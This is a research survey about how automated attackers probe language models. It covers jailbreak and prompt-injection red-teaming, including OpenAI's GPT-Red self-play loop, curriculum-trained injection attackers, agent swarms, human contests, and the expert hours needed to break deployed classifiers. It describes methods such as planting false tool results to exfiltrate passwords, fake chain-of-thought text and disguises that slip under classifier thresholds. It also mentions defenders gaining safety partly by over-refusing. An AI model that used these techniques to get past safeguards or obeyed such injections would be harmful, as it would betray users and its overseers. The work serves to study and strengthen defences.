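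Two other teams have used similar loops without access to weights, the closest thing to a replication of *Claudini*. Gautam and colleagues had a coding agent revise a program that writes jailbreaks. On models the agent had not practiced on, its prompts succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the strongest existing collection. The whole project cost $116 and took about 15 hours. In a separate comparison on GPT-4.1, the average success rate late in the run was 79% when the agent could rewrite anything, 64% when it could only add templates and change settings, and 46% when it could change only numerical settings.

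*Agent Hacks Agents* provides more mixed evidence. Its agents form a hypothesis about why an attack should work, test it, and keep explanations that survive repeated tests. With one attempt at each new case, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time against coding agents, compared with 32.8% for the best rival automated method. But the fixed attacks published with the benchmarks averaged about 37%, higher than any rival method, and slightly outperformed the new system on one of the three benchmarks. An automated attacker should therefore have to beat these fixed attacks as well as other automated methods.

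Neither team attacked Progent, CaMeL or ROPE. Narisetty and colleagues would most like to see such systems tested with an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the rules permit.

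## Do the failures that automated attackers find stay fixed?

Once a developer adds the missing check to the label printer, the program stops every request for more than eight stars, and another programmer can confirm this by reading the new line. A model has no such line to change, so to fix a jailbreak or a prompt injection, a developer collects examples of the attack and trains the model, or a filter in front of it, to handle them correctly. The training adjusts millions or billions of numbers at once, and the developer can only find out by further testing whether the model now resists the whole class of attack or just recognizes the wording of the examples.

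A developer who only replays the examples can't tell these outcomes apart. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 web-browsing tasks with planted instructions. Against GPT-5.5, the instructions succeeded on 0.49% of tasks in their original wording. When an attacker could revise them and make up to 64 attempts per task, the figure rose to 65.23%. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 2.05% to 30.66%. The test doesn't show whether either model had trained on similar instructions, but a developer who replayed only the originals would have thought the problem was almost solved.

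### Teaching a filter from one example

Developers can retrain a small filter more quickly than the model behind it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter could learn from a single example of each kind of attack. They used six jailbreak strategies against three models, all protected by the same filter, an input classifier. For each strategy, they gave another language model one successful jailbreak and had it make 1,000 attempts to write similar ones for other harmful requests. Then they trained the filter on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

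The success rate of new attacks that used the same six strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tested a variant of each strategy that was left out of the classifier's training, such as the same kind of disguise with a different cipher. The success rate of these variants fell by a factor of more than 15. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was about 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the imitations. Another defense, which used text-matching rules written by a language model, also worked well against the original six strategies, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the variants than the classifier's did.

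These results are encouraging for a filter, but the variants were fixed in advance. A real attacker would look for a new variant once the old attack stopped working, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the filter learns might design attacks to evade it. Their approach also requires the developer to notice the first successful attacks. That may be acceptable if each success does little harm, but they warn against relying on the approach alone where a single reply could do serious damage.

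### One round of self-play

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to produce the variants before release. OpenAI had trained its earlier models on attacks from people, prompted models and real misuse, but says models can quickly overfit to collections of this size. In self-play, the attacker and the defenders train at the same time, so the attacks change as the defenders improve.

Suppose a user has asked an agent to find a contract in a company's files. A round of training goes as follows:

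1. The training system selects an environment, which consists of the conversation, a set of files and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result, and a goal, such as getting the agent to send a password to an outside address. The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original search result.
3. The attacker drafts a false search result and tries it on the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, often with the probabilities of the defender's words and comments from a judge. It revises the draft and tries again until it is satisfied or runs out of time. The system discards these trial runs.
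4. The system checks that the final attack is valid. A search result in an impossible format, for example, would earn the attacker a reward of zero.
5. The system puts the attack into the original task and lets the defender continue from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the agent sends the password. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finding the contract.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

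The validity check prevents the attacker from winning in ways a real outsider couldn't. GPT-Red also trained on some jailbreaks, and for these the system rejects any attack that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation. The defender's reward keeps the agent from refusing every task, which would make it safe from all injections but useless.

The third step depends on feedback from failed attempts. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, this feedback did the small attacker more harm than good. OpenAI found that feedback helped a much stronger attacker. For the same number of queries, revising one attack succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the advantage was clearest when the attacker had many queries.

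### Why OpenAI used many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse because any attack that beat that defender earned the full reward. The defender would then learn to resist only a narrow class of attacks.

OpenAI's solution was to train the attacker against many defenders that were resistant to different attacks. No single attack beats all of them, so the attacker does better if it looks for each defender's weaknesses. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks that the attacker had found for each one on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. The experiment doesn't show how many kinds of attack the attacker could produce.

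It also helped that the defenders kept learning. The attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker did not seem to forget old strategies, since its later versions did better than its earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. Attackers trained against defenders that weren't learning did well mainly against those defenders and were more likely to repeat themselves.

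### What GPT-5.6 learned

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then tested the result in several ways. The failure rates range from zero to almost half.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, in environments left out of training | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections in a simulated contest | GPT-Red, which could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 first | under 4% |
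| Held-out attacks and domains | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | 11% to 50% |
| Contest entries from 2025 | People who had attacked other models | 0% |

A direct injection is a chat message that tries to override the developer's instructions, for example by getting the model to reveal a secret PIN. An indirect injection is hidden in something the model reads while working. The simulated contest used indirect injections in scenarios unlike those in GPT-Red's training, and OpenAI switched off the protections outside the model.

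To test GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks, OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked against a defender, then trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also left out of training one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and all agentic coding. OpenAI reports that robustness, the share of attacks the model withstands, was between 50% and 89% in these tests.

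The first and third rows differ partly because they count different attacks. The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including poor ones. Suppose one attack in 200 works 10% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate would be 0.05%, but a test of only the strong attacks would give 10%. The held-out set concentrates on strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks. Some apparent failures may also be scoring errors, because OpenAI says noisy labels and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

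The figure for the simulated contest is also an average over attempts. At 4% per attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time.

The third row best shows whether training taught GPT-5.6 a general skill or only how to resist GPT-Red's usual attacks. The model withstood at least half of the attacks even on tasks it had not trained for, so it learned something general, but its protection was far from complete. It was much stronger against some classes of attack that GPT-Red had found. For example, GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2% of "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which plant text that imitates the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9%. OpenAI also tested whether the model had become safer only by refusing more or doing less, and found that its normal capabilities were unaffected.

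OpenAI names several limits of GPT-Red. It has had less training on attacks that span several turns of conversation, on images and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The results above are therefore mainly about prompt injection through text, and provide little evidence on whether retraining can permanently close a jailbreak for weapons advice. GPT-Red can also edit only one tool response or a limited set of files, so it cannot act as an attacker who controls several of the pages an agent reads. People may also think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

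### Moving attacks compared with fixed ones

GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in more than its exposure to GPT-Red, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from self-play. In OpenAI's controlled experiment on a smaller model, defenders improved fastest against an attacker that was also learning. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for jailbreaks, using two versions of a model with eight billion parameters. One version was trained with the paper's method, Self-RedTeam, in which the model alternates between writing attacks and responding to them. The other was trained on a fixed collection of attacks. Both also practiced ordinary conversation.

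On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against the self-play model and 43.2% against the fixed-attack model that also had conversation practice. The gap was smaller on a set of well-known "do anything now" jailbreaks, at 39.6% and 45.2%. Part of the self-play model's advantage may come from refusing more, since it answered 80.6% of harmless requests worded to look suspicious, compared with 89.4% for the other model. The paper's headline improvement of 65.5% on WildJailbreak overstates the benefit of self-play because it compares the self-play model with a fixed-attack model that had no conversation practice. When both models had that practice, the attack success rate was about 44% lower for the self-play model.

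Self-play also made the attacks 21.8% more varied, by an embedding-based measure. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its instructions were about something else.

Liu and colleagues also prove that self-play would produce a perfectly safe defender if training reached an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero and a harmful reply scores less than zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker would use it every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the two sides could not have been at equilibrium. The argument is sound but gives little assurance in practice, because "safe" means only that the judge approves of the reply, and nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.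 It evidently hadn't in this case, since attacks on WildJailbreak still succeeded 24.0% of the time.

### What outsiders found in GPT-5.6

Attacks on a retrained model may all fail only because the attacker was unable to learn. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of retraining models to resist prompt injection. The paper tests its own defense against PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which got no useful signal to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

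Their caution was sensible, as later experiments with the same attacker against GPT-5.6 show. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, with only the access that any paying developer has. Their attacker had just four billion parameters. When they used PISmith to train it directly against either model, it never succeeded.

Like GRPO, PISmith learns only from groups of attacks that contain both successes and failures. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attacks is mixed is

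1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

If 5% of attacks succeed, about 56% of groups of 16 attacks contain both successes and failures. If only one in 10,000 succeeds, about 0.16% of groups do, and the attacker has almost nothing to learn from.

Yin and colleagues solved this by training the attacker on a series of increasingly resistant models. Before each stage, they checked that the attacker could sometimes beat the next model. The table shows the share of 560 test cases in which at least one of ten attacks succeeded.

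| Models the attacker trained on, in order | Success against Luna | Success against Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under attack | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then the model under attack | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

A tester who stopped after the first row would have concluded that both models were extremely secure. Starting with a weak model wasn't enough either, because GPT-4o-mini was so easy to beat that the attacker learned nothing it could use on Luna.

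These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's. The final attacker succeeded in 69.6% of attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. Both rates are well above the 4% in OpenAI's simulated contest, but the tasks were different and the models were set to reason less. OpenAI's 0.05% figure is for direct injections against Sol, a third model in the family.

Newer models were still vulnerable to these attacks. The attacker trained on Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a later model it had never encountered. Against a Qwen model that other researchers had retrained to resist adaptive injections, it succeeded in 87.1% of cases. Yin and colleagues also trained the attacker further on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and it succeeded against that model in 82.3% of cases. Meta had reported that the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, was more resistant to prompt injection,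 but the same attacker still succeeded against it in 73.9% of cases. The benchmark's stock attack never worked on GPT-6-Luna or either version of Muse Spark.

### When both sides get stronger

Even a partial fix is valuable if it makes the next successful attack much harder. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the compute needed for an attack changes with the compute used for defense. Most of their experiments used classifiers, such as spam detectors, built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of defensive training, they attacked the current model with GCG, which uses gradients to optimize a string added to the text, and then trained the model on both attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

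They then calculated how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. The relationship was roughly

attack compute needed ∝ (defense compute)^b,

with b below 1 for every model size. If b were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent 100 times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. An attacker who matched each increase in the developer's spending would therefore gain ground. This is less favorable to defenders than Böhme and Falk's imagined case in fuzzing, where an attacker with the same fuzzer and twice Google's machines had only a small chance of finding anything new.

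Larger models were harder to attack for a given amount of defensive training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually require more resources than defending it. They did not reach that point, and they note that more efficient training methods or additional filters could also change which side has the advantage.

The same experiments show that a learned fix can be narrow. The models were trained on attack strings at the end of a text. This training also made them more resistant to a weaker attack algorithm, and the larger models kept most of their protection when the string was 90% of the way through the text. But when the string came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

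Counting computing power also leaves out improvements in the attacker's skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 16 copies of a model search for injections together. The copies shared notes and their best attempts, and together could query the target 320 times in each of 100 scenarios. When the attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash or an older Gemini model, the newer Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 queries in nearly every scenario. When Argon was also the attacker, it withstood the first 150 queries in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%.

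Argon's developers could easily have missed this weakness, because recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks from a public contest. But the new test was unusual. The attacker tried to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a search for a tutor, so a model trained to refuse dangerous actions would have had no danger to detect. The researchers had also switched off Google's protections outside the model. The results don't show how often a real theft would succeed, but Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

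An older model also looked much less secure against a stronger attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in 73% of scenarios when it attacked itself, but the same, unchanged model did so in only 34% when Argon was the attacker.

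## Do automated attackers find what human experts find?

In 2024, people were still much better than automated methods at breaking the newest defenses. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced testers at Scale AI with six automated methods, including GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer. Both attacked defended versions of a small Llama 3 model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

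The testers worked through an ordinary chat window. Up to three of them tried each request separately, and each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. An attack counted only if the tester, a second person and GPT-4o all judged the reply harmful. The last column of the table shows the share of requests on which at least one of the six automated methods succeeded.

| Defense | Human testers | Any automated method |
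|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% |

The zero for CYGNET comes from its developers' own tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the human result. If the zero is roughly right, a developer relying on automated tests would have thought CYGNET was safer than RR, although people broke CYGNET more often.

The study varied both the type of attacker and the length of the conversation. Every automated method had to succeed with a single message, while about 92% of the human testers' successes took a longer conversation. The testers also cost far more than the automated methods. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better attackers.

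People adapted in ways that the programs of the time could not. In a survey afterwards, one tester described a trick that often worked on CYGNET but almost never on LAT, and the different trick that replaced it. But much of the human advantage came from the weakness of early automation. A year later, Nasr and colleagues used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to beat RR, the Circuit Breakers defense, every time.

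### Who chose to automate

The first large comparison to favor automation came from Crucible, a website where people practice attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles, most of which involved making a chatbot reveal a secret. The paper counted all of a user's attempts at one puzzle as a single case. Users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of cases where they automated at least part of the work, compared with 47.6% of cases where they did everything by hand.

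Automation here usually meant a script that a person wrote to send many variations of an idea. Only 347 of the roughly 6,600 user-puzzle pairs involved any automation. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairs where they relied on automation alone, and in 63.1% of the 187 where they also worked by hand.

Users chose whether to automate, so the two groups differed in more than their methods. Someone who writes a script for a puzzle is probably more skilled and more determined than someone who types a few messages and leaves. The average automated session had 472.5 attempts, and the average manual session had eight. The researchers also classified sessions partly by their number of requests, labeling those with more than 1,000 as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. The manual group therefore contains most of the people who gave up early.

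Another bias works in the opposite direction. People tend to automate a puzzle only after they have failed to solve it by hand, so they used scripts on harder puzzles on average. Nobody can tell from these data how large either bias is. An experiment that randomly assigned users to work with or without scripts would avoid both.

Selection also complicates the finding that people were faster. Successful manual solvers took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues attribute the difference partly to human intuition on creative tasks. In one example, a person obtained a secret in 12 messages by disguising the request as a riddle, while a script working on a different puzzle needed 614. But a person who can solve a puzzle in two minutes has no reason to write a script, so quick solutions would be counted as manual even if intuition played no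 part. Their clearest case of faster manual solving, 3.9 minutes compared with 25.8, is on a puzzle they classify as systematic exploration, the kind of task they expect to suit automation.

### What a crowd can do

Contests show what people achieve when many of them attack at once for thousands of dollars in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. They made 1.8 million attempts in 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical clerk's assistant to disclose another patient's records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at every task at least once. The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success.

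After the contest, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the crowd's successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the tasks with one attack per task, and most failed on nearly all of them with 100.

Skill varies widely in such crowds. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 11 puzzles. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one puzzle, and only 74 solved the last, which required several steps. All but one of those 74 had solved at least ten puzzles. A company that hires a few testers at random could therefore get much worse results than the contest totals suggest.

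Crowds of human attackers also repeat themselves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a contest from late 2025 in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. When the researchers grouped similar successful attacks, the largest group contained 63 near-copies of one template, all from a single participant. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

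This resembles mode collapse in a trained attacker, and it has the same cause if participants earn credit for each success, even if it resembles the last one. It also helps explain why successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout the contest, whereas the effort needed to find new bugs in fuzzing rises exponentially. The contest counted every attack that worked, including those similar to earlier ones, while the fuzzing studies counted only distinct bugs.

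A few attacks transferred to other models much better than the rest. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten an open Qwen model, one of the weakest, worked on Opus.

### GPT-Red against the contestants

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in a simulated internal copy of this contest. It reported that GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

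The 13% probably reflects how well a typical human attack worked, since OpenAI's technical paper describes the measure as an average attack success rate. It can't be the share of scenarios in which the original crowd broke GPT-5.1, because the lowest share for any model was 35% (13 of 37 scenarios, for Claude Opus 4.5), according to Dziemian and colleagues. The result is good evidence that GPT-Red is far better than a typical contestant, but it doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with the best few contestants or with everything the crowd found together.

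GPT-Red could also practice on the target before submitting an attack. To find out how much this helped, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, the model it had trained GPT-Red from. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target. Its success rate rose substantially when it could query the target and revise, and GPT-Red did better still with the same access.

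Since GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, the difference between those last two results is a fairly clean measure of what the training added. Part of the difference came from GPT-Red's tendency to make more trial queries, but it also had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, the two models progressed at a similar rate through the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

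Human contestants could also read an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they made about four attempts for every submission. Access alone therefore doesn't explain why they did worse. But they didn't know which model they were attacking, because the organizers hid the names, and they divided their time among 13 models. GPT-Red had trained specifically against OpenAI's models.

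The organizers wrote the scenarios that both sides worked on, specifying the user's task, where the attacker could insert text and the harmful action to aim for. That makes the comparison fair, but it removes the part of a human tester's job that involves noticing that an action could be harmful or that outsiders can write to a particular file. So the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's caution that people may come up with attacks that GPT-Red would not.

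### When the target is more capable than the attacker

GPT-Red's advantage over people may grow as models improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, after removing the attackers' tendency to refuse. Each attacker used four methods modeled on human tactics, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers kept the result of the most successful method for each pairing.

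They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the step from 95% to 98% counts for more than the step from 50% to 53%. For a typical target, the attack success rate then followed

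logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

When the two models are equally capable, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. The rate rises toward 100% as the attacker becomes more capable relative to the target, and falls toward zero as it becomes less capable.

Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to forecast how well a human tester would do against future models, assuming a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The table applies the formula to targets with four different scores.

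| Target's exam score | Predicted success rate of a human tester |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If this is right, even experienced people who try to outwit a model in conversation will find less and less. The formula also implies that an existing product becomes less safe whenever someone releases a more capable open model, because attackers can use that model against it. Kurakin and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.8 Flash fit that prediction.

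The forecast for people is much less certain than the curve for models, because no people took part in the experiments. Exam scores are also a crude measure of attacking skill. Among the models, attack success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering, perhaps because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. Four early Llama models also resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, so heavy safety training can partly make up for lower capability.

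Contests with human attackers only weakly support the formula. If people's attacking abilities are roughly fixed, they should do clearly worse against more capable models. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between a model's score on a hard science exam and how often contestants broke it. This is in the predicted direction, but with 13 models it could easily be chance. The model's developer mattered more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Zou and colleagues also found little consistent relationship in the earlier contest. However, both contests consisted largely of attacks on agents, whereas the formula comes from jailbreaks of chatbots, where a capable model may be better at recognizing what a user really wants.

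Specialized training can also overcome a large gap. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model trained to attack might do better than its exam score suggests, but they thought such attackers transferred poorly to new targets. Yin and colleagues' small attacker has since transferred well to GPT-6-Luna. The formula is therefore most useful for predicting what a model without such training can do by persuasion. A human tester can also do better than the formula predicts by using a capable model as a tool.

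### Which failures each side finds

None of these studies measured how much the weaknesses found by human experts and automated attackers overlap. Google did measure this kind of overlap for a fuzzer and an AI agent on the same code. These studies mostly compare success rates, and two attackers with equal rates could have found entirely different weaknesses. The attacks themselves give some indication of the overlap.

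People came up with many of the basic attack ideas. Panfilov and colleagues list three that automated search did not naturally produce, but that worked on many models once people had discovered them: spreading a request over several messages, asking about the past instead of the present, and splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Programs can now use all three. Crescendo, one of the four methods Panfilov and colleagues used in their experiments, automates the gradual conversation that gave human testers such an advantage in 2024.

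White-box search finds failures that people almost certainly would not, such as strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply. Trained attackers also use repetitive methods. For example, GPT-Red worked out one model's secret PIN by narrowing the range of possible numbers with each query. A person could think of that method, but few would carry it out across thousands of targets.

Some failures that automated attackers find are of doubtful value. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. A human tester would probably recognize that the rule was badly worded and move on, although a developer might still want to know about the problem.

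Human experts and automated attackers have also found the same weakness independently. OpenAI describes the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning, as a novel class that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. But Zou and colleagues had already listed it among the common tactics in the spring 2025 contest, under the name "faux reasoning". By the end of that year it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red evidently reached the idea without being shown it, which gives some hope that automated search can replace human invention. Since people found the attack first, though, GPT-Red's version stands out mainly for how reliably it worked on GPT-5.1.

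On this evidence, automated attackers now find more failures than most people do when someone has already specified the system, the attacker's access and the harmful outcome. People still have a stronger record of devising new scenarios and new kinds of attack. The evidence for automation is weakest for long conversations, on which GPT-Red has had relatively little training. OpenAI also found that GPT-Red readily follows examples or general guidance about strategy, so a tester who discovers a new kind of attack can have GPT-Red produce many variations.

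## How much harder have deployed safeguards become to break?

Attack success rates are a poor way to track deployed safeguards over several years, because the attacks, the requests and the judges keep changing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023, also uses a simpler measure, the time an expert red teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak. This is close to what a developer wants to know, because a safeguard that can't stop every attacker may still make attacks too slow and expensive for most of them.

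### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figures come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one's.

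Part of that gap arose because the expert could use an already public jailbreak on the first system but had to invent one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public jailbreak, and the gap might have been much smaller if both tests had required a new one. The second developer had still made real progress, because many would-be attackers can only copy what others have published.

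The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and later found one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the institute's researchers developed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that an agent carries out in several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. This test and the earlier one that took seven hours concerned different kinds of harm, so the similar times don't show that progress had stalled.

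UK AISI found that the same model took much longer to break for biological misuse than for other malicious requests, and that models answered some of those other requests without any jailbreak. Developers often build a monitoring model for one kind of misuse, which leaves others less protected. They can also block a subject more freely when it has few legitimate uses. Cybersecurity requests are harder to block because attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software.

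Safeguards differ just as much between developers. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. The institute attributes this mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defenses and which of its systems get the strongest ones. Models with public weights were among the easiest to break. Anyone can cheaply train away their refusals or switch off a separate monitor, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

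More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In the institute's analysis of the spring 2025 contest, models' science exam scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can even help the attacker, who can get a request past a weaker monitoring model by writing it in an obscure language or a code that only the stronger model understands. Ball and colleagues' proofs depend on a similar gap between a model and its filter.

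### What expert hours leave out

The time it takes to develop an attack depends on who is attacking. The institute's testers are specialists, and it expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. The testers also presumably knew more tricks and had better software in the second test than they did six months earlier. If so, the rise in hours understates how much the safeguards improved. Better tools could also make the hours fall in a future test, even if the safeguards are no weaker.

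Official testers also get help that outsiders don't. OpenAI describes red teaming its biological safeguards jointly with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to have its own technical staff work alongside them. Someone without such help would probably need more time to find the same jailbreak.

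But attackers as a group may need to spend those seven hours only once. After someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

The comparison also measured whether the model complied, and UK AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk. The answers might be wrong, or a novice might be unable to use them.

### Classifiers with a wide margin

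The institute links the progress on biological misuse to added layers of protection, including better refusal training, faster repair of universal jailbreaks and real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic also relied heavily on classifiers to guard against cyberattacks when it released Fable 5 in June 2026.

Classifiers can resist disguised requests better if the developer sets them to block mildly suspicious requests as well as clearly dangerous ones. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly dangerous) and blocks everything above 60. A disguise that lowers a dangerous request's score from 90 to 50 gets it through. If the developer blocks everything above 20 instead, the same disguise fails, and the attacker has to find one that hides nearly every sign of danger. But the classifier then also blocks harmless requests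 that score 30 or 40.

Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). They are supposed to allow ordinary debugging. "Low-risk dual use", such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, falls between these. Anthropic doesn't consider such requests very worrying, but the classifiers block a large fraction of them as part of a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

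In the weeks before the launch, the company's own teams, the US government, the UK institute and several private organizations attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

If the testers spent 3,000 hours, and each hour had the same independent chance of success, the rule of three would put the rate below about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Finding one would then take, on average, more than a hundred times as long as the seven hours in the earlier test. But hours of testing aren't independent, because people on the same team share ideas and blind spots.

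In February 2026, UK AISI reported a fully automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute helped test Fable 5 a few months later and presumably still had that attack, so the lack of a known universal jailbreak at launch suggests that the newer safeguards were stronger. Anthropic said that people would probably find one eventually.

Other automated attackers found narrower failures in Fable 5. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three judge models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept revising their attempts. These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because an attacker can get a model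 to comply with many harmful requests one at a time without finding a single method that works on most of them. The ten categories also probably included subjects that Fable 5's strictest classifiers don't cover.

### Why failed attempts cost an outsider more

A developer can make 10,000 failed attempts to break its own model's safeguards and pay only for the computing power, but an outsider also risks detection with each failure. If a classifier blocks 99 of an outsider's 100 attempts, the developer has 99 records of someone trying to get past it, and can connect them if they come from one account.

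Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt leads the developer to close the account with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

s / [s + (1 − s)d].

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and 5% of failures lead to closure, the chance that an account succeeds before it is closed is about 2%. The attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average, but also needs about 51 accounts, each lasting about 20 attempts. If the developer raises the closure rate to 20%, the attacker needs about 200 accounts. The added difficulty depends on how hard it is to open a new account and whether the developer can tell that the same person opened it.

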